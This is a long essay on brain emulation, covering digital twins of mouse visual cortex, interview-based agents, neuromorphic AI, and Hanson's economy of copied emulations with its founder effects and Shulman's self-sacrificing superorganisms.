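Wang, Fahey and colleagues built a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). The mice were genetically modified so that their active neurons glowed. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched video clips while a microscope recorded thousands of its neurons through a window in the skull. The recordings covered about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice.

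The twin is a neural network with four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to determine which part of the screen the mouse was looking at. Another takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil width, because visual neurons respond differently when an animal is alert. Both feed the core, by far the largest part, which turns the video into a set of abstract features. The last part, the readout, predicts each recorded neuron's activity as a weighted sum of those features at one spot in the picture.

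Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, then froze it and fitted only the three smaller parts to each new mouse. They scored the predictions by how well they correlated with the real responses, on a scale where 1 is the best any model could do given that a neuron's responses to the same clip vary. With the shared core, less than half an hour of recordings from a new mouse was enough for a typical score above 0.65, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

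The twin also predicted responses to moving dots and drifting stripes, though it was trained only on natural videos. For neurons that respond strongly to lines at a particular angle, the twin's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within four degrees of the measured one. This makes twins useful for experiments that would take too long to run on a live animal. For *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, researchers screened more than a million images on each modelled neuron.

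### A model that never used the wiring map

Another mouse shows how far a twin is from an emulation. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 of its neurons over a week while it watched films and sports clips. The researchers then cut the same cubic millimetre of its cortex into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them for about six months. The resulting map has more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had given this combination, the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something it was no use asking for.

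An emulation of that piece of cortex would start with the map, but Wang and colleagues made their twin without it. They took the core they had trained on the eight other mice and fitted the remaining parts to this mouse's recordings, about 42 minutes at a time, which gave typical scores between 0.58 and 0.76. Working from activity was practical because nobody can yet calculate from a picture of a neuron how it will respond, but a network can learn that from enough examples. Mapping also destroys the tissue, which limits the time for recording, and a twin lets researchers keep running experiments after the mouse is dead.

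Some of the brain's structure can still be inferred from its activity. The readout learns 512 numbers for each neuron, and Wang and colleagues used these alone to predict which of four visual areas a neuron was in, with 68 per cent accuracy (25 per cent by chance). They also predicted which of 11 cell types it belonged to, with 32 per cent accuracy (9 per cent by chance). Other MICrONS studies used the same numbers to help predict which neurons connect to which.

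Training the twin's network on more recordings would not make it contain the brain's workings. The layers of its core don't correspond to cells, and the modelled neurons never signal to one another, since each reads separately from the core. Deleting half of them would leave the other half's activity unchanged, unlike in a mouse. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, says that passive recordings struggle to determine a model's settings uniquely, so researchers also need to disturb neurons and see what changes. The twin's results can also be hard to interpret. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the twin places the spot each neuron responds to nearer the centre of the screen than standard measurements do, but leaves it uncertain whether the network or the standard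 measurements were biased.

### Four questions

Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria measure how good an emulation is. To decide whether a program is an emulation of somebody at all, four questions help:

- Does it come from one individual?
- Does it carry that individual's memories?
- Does it reproduce the workings of the brain, or only the outputs?
- Would the individual's friends, and the individual, recognise it?

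Only part of the mouse's digital twin is based on that mouse, because the model's core was trained on data from eight others. The twin covers a patch of visual cortex in animals passively watching a screen. It doesn't contain the mouse's memories, and it doesn't change once fitted.

Whether the twin reproduces the mouse's inner workings depends on the scale. Neural firing is part of the inner workings of the mouse as a whole, and the twin predicts it well. But for a single neuron, firing is an output, and the twin leaves out the signals between neurons that cause it. If thinking consists in neurons affecting one another, as functionalists suppose, the twin does not think. A cage-mate could not recognise the mouse in the twin either, because the twin has no body or behaviour.

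Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a similar model for humans, which predicts how a person's brain will respond to almost any sight or sound. According to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, its predictions correlate at about 0.4 with the best brain-scan data. For people outside its training data, it predicts the group's average response better than most members' own brain responses do. It models an average person, and no real person matches that average exactly. Modelling a particular person's brain is harder, and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins says in Stanford University's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that it is quite beyond researchers at this point.

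### AI that borrows from the brain

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes another kind of brain-derived AI, which he calls neuromorphic. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation the same year, he says that a full understanding of the brain is a very long way off, but that programmers may not need one. They already know that the brain is a neural network, learns from rewards and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. With a few more such principles, somebody might build a working AI from "elements cribbed from biology" without making it biologically realistic.

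Such an AI would not be based on any particular person, and it would have no one's memories or old friends. It would reproduce some of the workings of brains, but only those that all human brains share. So copying the workings of brains is not enough to make an emulation, and neither is copying their outputs.

Investors are already funding AI inspired by the human brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that develops such AI and hopes to make it use far less power than language models do. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying feathers or muscles. A neuromorphic AI would draw on close study of the brain, but it still wouldn't be a copy of one.

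### A thousand people interviewed

Interview agents are close to the opposite of neuromorphic AI, because they imitate particular people without copying anything from their brains. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. They gave each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers to a long social survey with the person's own.

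The agents built from interviews matched 69.4 per cent of the participants' answers, and agents that also had the person's answers to other survey questions matched 72.8 per cent. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched 79.5 per cent of their own earlier answers. Always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person, would have matched 59.3 per cent. The interviews therefore closed half of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, and the extra survey answers brought it to two thirds.

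The participants also played five games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much to share with someone else. The interviews and surveys didn't help the agents predict these choices. Agents that had them were off by 0.29 on average, while agents that knew only facts such as age and sex were off by 0.27. The participants' own choices changed by 0.21 over the two weeks. The agents' choices were too close to those of someone maximising earnings.

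Like the mouse's digital twin, an interview agent combines a large core trained on many individuals with a small part fitted to one. The agent's memories are limited to what came up in a two-hour interview. Asked about anything else, it would probably make something up, as Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on a person's diary would.

Park and colleagues did not ask anyone's friends to judge the likeness. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes being like a particular person from being like a human in general. A chatbot playing a fictional character can do the second. The strictest test of the first is a judge who knows the person, and a spouse will notice things that a colleague won't. Brunet conjectures that copying someone's style and values is enough to fool strangers for a short time. Over months or years, a spouse would notice that events don't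 change the copy as they would have changed the original.

The people being modeled can also judge the likeness themselves, because the process leaves their brains intact. *OpenSideloading* describes a method in which people write down their memories and rules of conduct for a language model, then correct it repeatedly until it answers as they would. Someone whose brain is destroyed by scanning can't correct the emulation this way. But people can correct an agent only on the subjects they think to raise. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called language models trained on interviews "the tractable form of brain upload", though he says the copy would be lossy and approximate.

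### Emulation from a lifetime of recordings

Some proposals fall between interviews and scans. In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, Catalin Mitelut suggests training models on large sets of neural and behavioural recordings, as a nearer goal than recording every neuron. *Longitudinal Neurodynamic Capture*, a self-published proposal written in response to the 2025 emulation report, takes this idea furthest. It argues that activity makes up the living mind, whereas the usual plan preserves a brain and then tries to infer its activity from its structure. It therefore proposes recording a living person for decades and building the emulation as the data accumulate.

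A model built from recordings of a living person's brain would be based on one individual, who would not have to die for it and could argue with it. Its memories are the weak point, because a summer the person never thought about during the recordings might leave no usable trace. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is very sceptical that anyone could use coarse measurements to infer the rules by which neurons change as they learn. Such measurements average over thousands or millions of neurons, so many different rules would fit them equally well.

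A model based on one person's brain is not necessarily an emulation of that person. The computer model with 86 billion neurons has wiring estimated from a coarse scan of one author's brain, according to Schons, but it is not remotely an emulation of him.

| | From one individual? | That individual's memories? | Workings or outputs? | Recognisable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate emulation of Dave | Yes | Yes | Workings | To his friends; Dave is not there to judge |
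| Digital twin of the mouse | In part; the core comes from eight others | No | Outputs of single neurons | No |
| Neuromorphic AI | No | No | Some workings common to all brains | No |
| Interview agent | In part; the language model comes from many people's writing | Only those told | Outputs | To the person, in part; friends untested |
| Model built from decades of recordings | Yes | Those that left a trace | Mostly outputs | Perhaps |

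Parfit thought any reliable cause of psychological continuity would do, so if a model built from recordings had most of a person's memories and character, it might hardly matter to him that different machinery produced them. Functionalists would object more, because on their view a model that reproduces only outputs may not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to have the memories.

### A world in which no one was uploaded

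Suppose the biological humans are gone by 2150 and the ten billion minds that remain are brain-derived AIs. They reason much as people do, get jokes, and hold elections. From outside, their world might look the same as a world of emulations, but unlike emulations, none of them remembers a childhood.

The difference is total for Dave, because even the theories most favourable to uploading, such as Parfit's and Walker's, need somebody who is psychologically continuous with him or of his type, and no such person exists. For people who use "humanity" to mean a lineage, the answer depends on what they accept as descent. Hanson would say the lineage had continued, since he counts AI that inherits our culture as our descendants, while Finneron-Burns would say it had ended, as she does for emulations. People who use "humanity" to mean a set of capacities would see no difference between the two worlds,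 as long as the AI was conscious.

The distinction also matters to people making plans now. The McGovern Institute at MIT quotes a researcher who says there is no scientific consensus on what a good enough emulation would be. He worries that people will hurt themselves by handing their health or agency over to a digital model that is not really "them". Someone who mistook an interview agent for an upload might think dying had become less serious.

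### Whether inherited patterns of thought are enough

One can reply that no generation has inherited its parents' memories. Children get a language, stories, ideas about right and wrong, and a way of reasoning. A language model trained on most of what people have written has more of all this than any child. *A Cosmic Echo*, a blog post, calls such models something like "mind-uploading for the collective unconscious", because predicting a text involves predicting the mind of its author. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also says that they already encode a rich model of human values, but only to argue that researchers don't need emulations to study those values.

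This is a serious argument, and because of it, anyone who cares about humanity but not about particular people needs another reason to prefer emulations. I think one reason is that knowing about a value is different from having it. Children, for example, do not learn to feel lonely from stories. A LessWrong reader, replying to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, distinguishes the cortex, which he thinks runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, from the part of the brain that holds our innate drives. He describes that part as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own odd job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Engineers could copy the learning algorithm and leave out the drives.

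The money games are a small piece of evidence for this worry. The agents got people's opinions from the interviews but did not treat other players as people do. Two hours of talk may simply reveal too little about how someone plays such games, or a better model might do better. But a child acquires human drives without anyone understanding them, and so would an emulation if the engineers copied the whole brain accurately. Brain-derived AI gets only the drives that somebody has worked out how to put in, or that training happens to produce. The same reader thinks that if humans can be good, a sufficiently human-like AI can be too, so he wants more research on those groups of neurons.

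### Why brain-derived AI may come first

People trying to emulate brains could easily produce brain-derived AI along the way. Bostrom expects emulation to yield "a distorted human-ish mind" before it is faithful enough to preserve someone's beliefs and personality. He thinks the research will probably spill over into neuromorphic AI even earlier. Eth (2017) reports that Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI a less safe route to human-level AI than either emulation or building from scratch, partly because the builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

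*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers will be able to reproduce some powerful parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole person, and that AI companies will use those parts. Emulating a person requires getting many things right, including fast signalling, slow chemical change, learning and the drives, and some are much harder than others. The post estimates that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would do harm, and only complete success would help.

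Machine learning makes the temptation worse. Where data are missing, researchers can train a network to fill the gap, much as Wang and colleagues trained one to model a patch of mouse visual cortex. But finding something that works is much easier than finding what the human brain does. The post imagines an emulation completed this way that behaves like a person for thirty seconds, then drifts because it doesn't learn as a human does. Its makers might well call it an upload, and its friends might agree at first.

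Some doubt that the spillover would be large. The reader on LessWrong argues that mapping wiring reveals little about how the brain learns, and that copying a system without understanding it is hopelessly slow. Even a fast modern computer, he says, can't simulate the chip of a 1972 video game transistor by transistor in real time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. It also expects advanced AI to be developed by other means before emulation arrives.

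It estimates that running one emulation would cost roughly $40,000 an hour, and concludes that a purpose-built AI would be better and cheaper for almost any mental task. If that is right, companies that wanted work done would stop at brain-derived AI, and only someone who wanted Dave in particular would have a reason to emulate him.

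## Hanson's emulation economy: a population copied from a few people

In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulations arrive while other AI is still less than halfway to human ability, so they get nearly all the jobs. Because emulations are programs and easy to copy, most of the workers are copies of a small number of people. The ten billion emulations of 2150 could all be accurate and conscious and still be copies of only a thousand originals.

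### How a few people come to do all the work

Hanson (1994) set out the mechanism in *If Uploads Come First*, two decades before the book. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her paintings, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what the copy could earn.

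Suppose, using invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the hardware to run an uploaded lawyer costs $5,000 a year, and she would find life worth living on $15,000. She would then agree to be copied, even if each copy started out in debt for its own computer. Each new copy lowers the wage a little, and she stops agreeing when it reaches $15,000. If another upload is content with $8,000, that one keeps copying after she has stopped and takes over the market. Wages fall to the least that any capable upload will accept, and Hanson points out that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of that upload.

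It would make little difference if most uploads refused to take part, as long as a few agreed and nobody stopped them. A trade that no upload had learned would not be safe either, because copies would borrow money to train for it if it paid well.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. On the invented figures, that means wages of $20,000 or less.

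Employers would keep choosing the same people because a brilliant em costs no more to run than a mediocre one. Today a firm hires the second-best engineer because the best one is busy, but with ems it could run another copy of the best. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson concludes that the extra pay for being smarter or healthier would mostly vanish. He adds that an em economy would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours, because lawyers would no longer be expensive.

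The cost of scanning is another reason to copy only a few people. Suppose the price had fallen a millionfold, to $8.6 million a person. A thousand scans would then cost $8.6 billion, or 86 cents per emulation in a population of ten billion. Hanson argued in 1994 that expensive scanning and cheap copying would favour whoever went first, since early uploads would have more experience and a proven record. He thought billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job. He also thought delaying the technology would make this worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

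However, Hanson thought a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative trades, though in contract law their sameness could be an advantage, because clients would know what they were getting. By 2016 he had settled on a somewhat larger number of originals. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects a few hundred, perhaps as many as a thousand, to provide all the variety an em economy needs.

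### Life in a clan

Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, and everyone knows each of them by a single name, such as John. Their originals are about as select as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The leading clans know one another very well and discriminate against less common ones, so a newcomer would struggle to break in.

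A clan does much of what a family, a bank and a trade union do now. It lends its members money, is liable for their debts, negotiates their pay and acts as a bloc in politics. Hanson thinks its members would trust one another more than identical twins do, partly because clans would try to stop them arguing or competing. A clan could also advise each member through a voice in the head, based on how similar copies had fared in the same situation.

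The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, pictures Elon Musk going to a bar with a friend who is also Elon Musk. The bartender, a third Musk, already knows what they drink. When one of the Musks falls for a Taylor Swift, he looks up how often Swifts have said yes to Musks. Hanson's ems would probably avoid that bar, because he expects them to include only one member of each clan in any social setting to keep relations from getting complicated.

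Many copies would not live long enough to have a social life. Copies that Hanson calls spurs do most em work. They start at the beginning of a working day, finish a task that may take an hour, and then end or retire. He expects ems to regard the ending of a spur as something like forgetting an afternoon. The reviewer for Reason suspects many spurs would disagree.

### What happens to the biological humans

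Hanson told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that all humans would quickly have to retire. Their wealth would grow fast, but their share of the world's wealth would fall. He expects emulations to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect.

Hanson recognized in 1994 that humans could be rich as a group while some individuals had nothing. Ordinary people would come out ahead if they held shares, property and stakes in the firms that lend to uploads, but people whose only asset was the ability to work would lose it. He advised readers to start diversifying, and thought that if politicians had to act, they should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. He also thought people who chose not to become highly copied uploads should get used to leaving descendants who were rich but marginal.

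Caplan objects to the word "marginal". He writes on Econlib that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the modern world's assets, nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company. On his reading, the humans are shareholders and the ems are their employees, at least until the ems take over.

Reason reports that Hanson thinks the economies that follow the em era could fill the Earth within a few decades, with poor prospects for the natural world. He doesn't predict that biological humans will go extinct, though. For his scenario to lead to the 2150 scenario of ten billion emulations and no biological humans, something else would have to happen, such as the retired humans no longer having children or the ems turning on them. Only the em clans would then be left, and it would start to matter how few people they were copied from.

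### Ten billion people, forty founders

If 1,000 originals supply ten billion emulations in equal shares, each has ten million copies. Equal shares are unlikely, because the process that narrows eight billion candidates to a thousand would also favour some of the thousand over others. If ten originals supply half the population and the other 990 split the rest equally, each of the ten has 500 million copies and each of the 990 has about five million.

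Counting originals no longer gives a good idea of how varied such a population is. Population geneticists and ecologists deal with this kind of lopsidedness by calculating an effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here that is:

10 × (0.05)² + 990 × (0.5 / 990)² = 0.025 + 0.00025 = 0.02525

1 / 0.02525 ≈ 40

The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two people picked at random are copies of the same original. In this population it is about one in 40, the same as if 40 originals had equal shares. The other 960 originals also have copies, but a visitor would seldom meet two copies of any one of them.

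| | Copies of the most copied original | Effective number of founders | Chance that at least two of ten random dinner guests share an original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 originals, equal shares | 10 million | 1,000 | 4 per cent |
| 1,000 originals, ten of whom supply half | 500 million | 40 | 65 per cent |
| Three dozen originals, equal shares | about 280 million | 36 | 75 per cent |

The last row roughly matches Hanson's 1994 picture, so a thousand clans of very unequal size are hardly more varied than the few dozen he started with.

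The effective number can also be used to predict how much of the variation in a measurable trait, such as height or talkativeness, is preserved. If the founders are chosen at random and copies stay like their originals, the expected proportion is 1 − 1/N, where N is the effective number. For 40 founders that is 97.5 per cent, because 40 random strangers differ from one another nearly as much as people in general do. Small numbers therefore do little harm to common kinds of variety. The damage comes from losing rare kinds and from employers not choosing at random.

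### What a thousand people leave out

Rare things such as small languages could be lost when so few people are chosen. If the thousand were picked at random from eight billion people, a language with ten million native speakers would have about a 71 per cent chance of having at least one among them, and a language with one million would have about a 12 per cent chance. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have far fewer speakers than that, so nearly all of them would disappear as mother tongues. Ems could still learn them from surviving books and recordings, but the only native speakers of Welsh, for example, might be copies of one person.

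Hanson expects the copied population to be less representative of humanity than a random selection would be. Because the most productive people get copied, he says, ems would tend to be smart, married, religious, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable, calm and good at getting up in the morning. They would perhaps work twelve hours a day. In 1994 he had argued that the process would also favour people who find life worth living even when it is hard, since they accept the lowest wages. Such an economy would have very few places for people who are lazy or melancholy, or who work best late at night and resent being managed.

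Caplan thinks the selection would be even harsher, with employers copying only docile people. He and Hanson disagree about how human the resulting population would be, but both expect employers to choose people for their value as workers, and neither expects anything close to a cross-section of humanity.

The balance of ages would change more than the balance of the sexes. Hanson expects only a modest difference in demand for male and female workers, and suggests that couples could compensate by running at different speeds. But most ems would have lived at least fifty subjective years, because productivity peaks then, and children would be rare enough to be celebrities. In 1994, Hanson had argued that children would be a poor investment because, with enough adults around, adults could supply new perspectives more cheaply than children could.

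Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams that work well together, but not their relatives. If an employer scanned a star engineer but not her husband, and made ten million copies of her, every copy would remember the wedding and miss him. If the whole population were copied from a thousand people, an ordinary person would have about one chance in eight million of being among them, and would almost certainly be left out along with their spouse and siblings. Everyone in the population would remember one of at most a thousand childhoods.

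Ems would also disagree less. If ten originals supplied half the population, an election that gave each em one vote would depend mostly on how ten personalities reacted to events. Copies with different jobs could still vote differently, though their clans would discourage them from quarrelling about it. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, and considers giving faster ems more votes. According to Reason, he expects em society to be much more conformist than ours.

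The emulation economy is in tension with Hanson's recent view of culture. In *AI is Acceleration*, a February 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that most human culture was well adapted to its circumstances until a few centuries ago, because variety was high and selection strong. He thinks both have since fallen, and that culture outside work has drifted into bad habits as a result. An economy of competing clans would restore selection, as he says. But its people would be copied from a thousand originals, most of them the same sort of person, so it would do little to restore variety.

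### Where the comparison with founder effects fails

When a small group starts a new population, it carries only a sample of its species' genes, so some variants vanish and others become common by luck. Biologists call this the founder effect. Hunters had reduced the northern elephant seal to perhaps a few dozen animals by the end of the nineteenth century. The seals now number well over 100,000 and have very little genetic variety, but nobody doubts that the species survived.

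In one respect, the comparison makes emulations look better than it should. Each generation of seals recombines the founders' genes, so any founder with living descendants eventually becomes an ancestor of nearly every seal. Emulated lines never merge like this, and a new member of the John clan would start out exactly like an older one. The many millions of people outside the thousand who have no other descendants would drop out of the human line, whereas in ordinary descent a few grandchildren are usually enough to stay in it.

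The comparison is too harsh in another respect, because emulations inherit experience. A seal can't pass on its knowledge of a good fishing ground in its genes, but a copy of an experienced em starts with everything the em knew. New customs could therefore take hold quickly. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures, and in 1994 he guessed that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest. He compared this to identical twins, who he says differ more when raised together than when raised apart.

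New languages could also appear. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about a humanity that reproduces by cloning, predicts that large clans would develop private languages, as some twins do, and speak a common one to outsiders. The notes also suggest that cloning could produce more extreme people, because clans would settle into the occupations that suited them best and exceptional combinations of traits would pass intact to the next generation. Emulation would preserve these combinations even better than cloning does, so an em world might have far more people like Napoleon than ours and far fewer who are unremarkable at everything.

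The loss of cultures might also be temporary, because ems would have time to develop new ones. In two years, ems running a thousand times faster than people would live through two millennia, about as long as Latin took to become French and Romanian. Spurs that last an hour would contribute little to such changes, but longer-lived copies could contribute more. Lost temperaments would probably be harder to recover. Experience changes people, but a world without melancholy founders would probably have fewer melancholy people however long it lasted.

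### Whether humanity gets through the bottleneck

If a plague spared only a thousand people and their descendants grew back to ten billion over the following centuries, nearly all languages and families would be lost, but hardly anyone would say that humanity had died out. So a loss of diversity is not extinction by itself, and anyone who accepts emulations as human seems bound to say that humanity also survives as a thousand clans. The clans continue the lineage under Hanson's definition of descent, and they have reason, culture and moral agency, which on another view are what humanity consists of.

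Someone might object that what survives is a thousand people, not the humanity of eight billion. If this objection were only about numbers, the plague would seem to refute it, since its thousand survivors were no more representative. But people judge the plague partly by what comes after it. The survivors have children who aren't exactly like any of them, and within a few generations there are again shy people, troublemakers and people who invent new kinds of music.

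In Hanson's economy, the population might never include anyone but copies of its founders. Raising a child costs more than making a copy, and a child earns nothing for years, so the same economic pressure that determined who was copied also discourages raising new minds. If the ten billion went on copying the same thousand people indefinitely, they would be like plague survivors who could neither have children nor die. That is a kind of survival, and most people would prefer it to an empty planet, but it is hard to call it the survival of humanity in the sense that made the plague story hopeful.

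Whether the two answers conflict therefore depends on whether the clans go on to raise children. If they learn to raise them from infancy and decide to pay for it, the bottleneck is a bad period in a long history. Hanson's ems might well want to, since they keep the human wish for children even if employers would rather they lost it. But ems who spent money on children would have less left for copying themselves, and would slowly become a smaller share of the population. Strong global rules on copying could prevent that, but Hanson thinks they would be hard to enforce. A world with such rules would also have less reason to rely on a thousand originals in the first place.

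How the founders are chosen raises a separate objection, which adding more founders would not remove. The plague kills people regardless of merit, whereas employers would choose the thousand for being profitable. A million founders selected for diligence would give a high effective number but still leave out much of what people are like.

### Doubts about the forecast

Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of his book's forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. But Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent without assuming them.

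Caplan's main objection to the economics is about the speed of growth. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so, partly because factories could soon make their own weight in machines within weeks or months. Caplan thinks hundreds of bottlenecks, from planning laws to shortages of materials, would slow growth, and on Econlib he interprets "much faster" growth as a few extra percentage points a year.

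The disagreement matters a good deal for the ten billion. Getting from 1,000 emulations to ten billion takes a little over 23 doublings, or less than two years at one doubling a month. At 6 per cent a year, which would be fast growth for an economy today, it would take about 275 years. The number of ems could grow faster than the economy at first, as they took over work that people do now. But on Caplan's view a population of clans would come gradually, and people would have decades to object to it or to have themselves scanned.

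Alexander makes a more basic criticism on Slate Star Codex. He doubts that emulation will come before other kinds of AI, and argues that Hanson treated the two very unevenly. Surveys of AI researchers generally put human-level AI less than fifty years away. Hanson relied instead on informal conversations with experts, who told him that their own fields had covered only 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. But he accepted an estimate of "roughly a century or so" for emulation from a few enthusiasts, without polling any neuroscientists.

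Alexander adds that engineers have rarely needed to copy biology, and that researchers were still struggling to emulate a worm. He expects that if ems came first, employers would alter them until they were hardly human, in which case the number of founders would be a minor concern.

### An economy that no longer needs the founders

Alexander was right about the order of events. Language models, which were built without scanning a brain, now write software and draft contracts, while the most complete brain emulation is a partial model of a fly. Hanson's scenario depended on a period in which computers were powerful enough to run a mind but nobody knew how to write one. In a 1994 footnote, he allowed that the hardware of the day might already be good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer. The software was missing, and people have since developed it without uploading anyone.

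This weakens the case for emulated workers much more than it weakens the argument about wages. That argument needs only workers that factories can reproduce quickly, whether or not they are emulations. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any work a person can.

Hanson's recent writing reflects the change. In the February 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he expects that once AIs can replace almost all human labour, human wages will fall to what an AI needs to subsist, well below what a person needs. He advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. He mentions ems twice, both times in brackets after AIs. When a reader on Overcoming Bias objected that emulation was still very far off, Hanson answered that he had made no claim about when it would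 be feasible. He hasn't dropped the scenario, though, and gave a talk on *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026.

The economy now taking shape has some of the features Hanson described. A few companies each train a small number of AI models and run very many copies of them, so a large amount of work comes from very few originals, none of them a person. If this continues, firms will have little reason to make ten million copies of an outstanding engineer, because AI models will already do the work.

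This makes a world populated entirely by emulations less likely, because it removes the strongest motive for making them in large numbers. But the people who did become emulations would do so for their own reasons, such as illness, fear of death or a family's request, and most would want one copy of themselves, or perhaps a spare. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, cited in Reason, thought it would become possible this century to upload ten billion people to a machine that filled a few cubic metres and cost a few hundred dollars to run. If scanning also became that cheap, such a population could have as many founders as members, including people who don't work hard. If scanning still cost $8.6 million per person, the founders would be those who could afford it.

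## Emulations edited for work: when a modified mind stops being human

A firm that runs ten million copies of one engineer could try small changes to her mind in different copies and see whether they work better. Hanson's clans start out as faithful copies of their founders, but employers would be under no economic pressure to keep them that way, and Alexander expected the alterations to go on until ems were hardly human. Unlike the accidental changes caused by a bad scan, these would be deliberate, and whoever made them would judge them by output.

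Suppose one of the ten billion emulations of 2150 is an accountant called Ruth, who was scanned at fifty-one. She has a husband and a son, sings in a choir, and once resigned because her firm wanted her to sign accounts she knew were false. Her new employer likes her work and wants more of it.

### Copies that accept deletion

Like most people, Ruth is at her best for only part of the day. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how a firm could keep her at her best all the time. The firm regularly saves the state of her emulation and finds the one in which she works fastest, say the one from half past nine on a Tuesday. When a client sends a job that takes less than an hour, the firm starts a copy from that state, takes the finished work and deletes the copy to free the computer for the next one. For a longer job, one copy reads the background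 papers, the firm saves her again, and further copies divide up the rest. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. Hanson's spurs work in much the same way.

But a copy of Ruth ends every hour, and she may not want to end. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared them to social insects. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but its hive survives.

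A firm might not have to edit anyone to get such workers, because some people already hold views that would lead them to accept deletion. A follower of Parfit might consider losing an hour-old copy while others carry on no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Other people care about their own survival but care about something else more. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could continue her life. Employers would look for founders like these and then strengthen their willingness to be deleted.

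Firms could also test the copies' loyalty. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved state, so a firm could put thousands of copies through staged temptations, watch what happened in the software, and learn how the rest would behave. Experience might later change a copy's loyalties, but a copy that accepts deletion after a few hours has little time to change.

Shulman also argues that even a selfish person would want to alter her successors. Suppose Ruth cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two people. She cares about both equally, but each will be as selfish as she is, caring only about herself and her own successors, and may cheat the other. Ruth is more likely to get what she wants now if the two care about each other, so she has a reason to change them before she divides.

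The gains would go beyond short jobs. A firm could train a million copies, each by a different method, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Once competition pushes wages down to the cost of the hardware, even a modest advantage lets one group outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insist on surviving can no longer afford to run.

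Governments could forbid all this, but if economies doubled every few weeks, as Shulman imagines, a country that did so might fall behind one that didn't. War would increase the pressure to allow it. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own people, a country of self-concerned individuals would hardly risk it. A superorganism could replace its dead as soon as it had built new hardware, and would regard the loss as little different from ordinary deletion.

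Hanson is sceptical in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that in nature and in business, strong loyalty is common in small groups and rare in large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may have no way to merge what they learned, so a group that keeps restarting from one saved mind would innovate less. People have also long been evolving to work in loyal teams, and pushing them further might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

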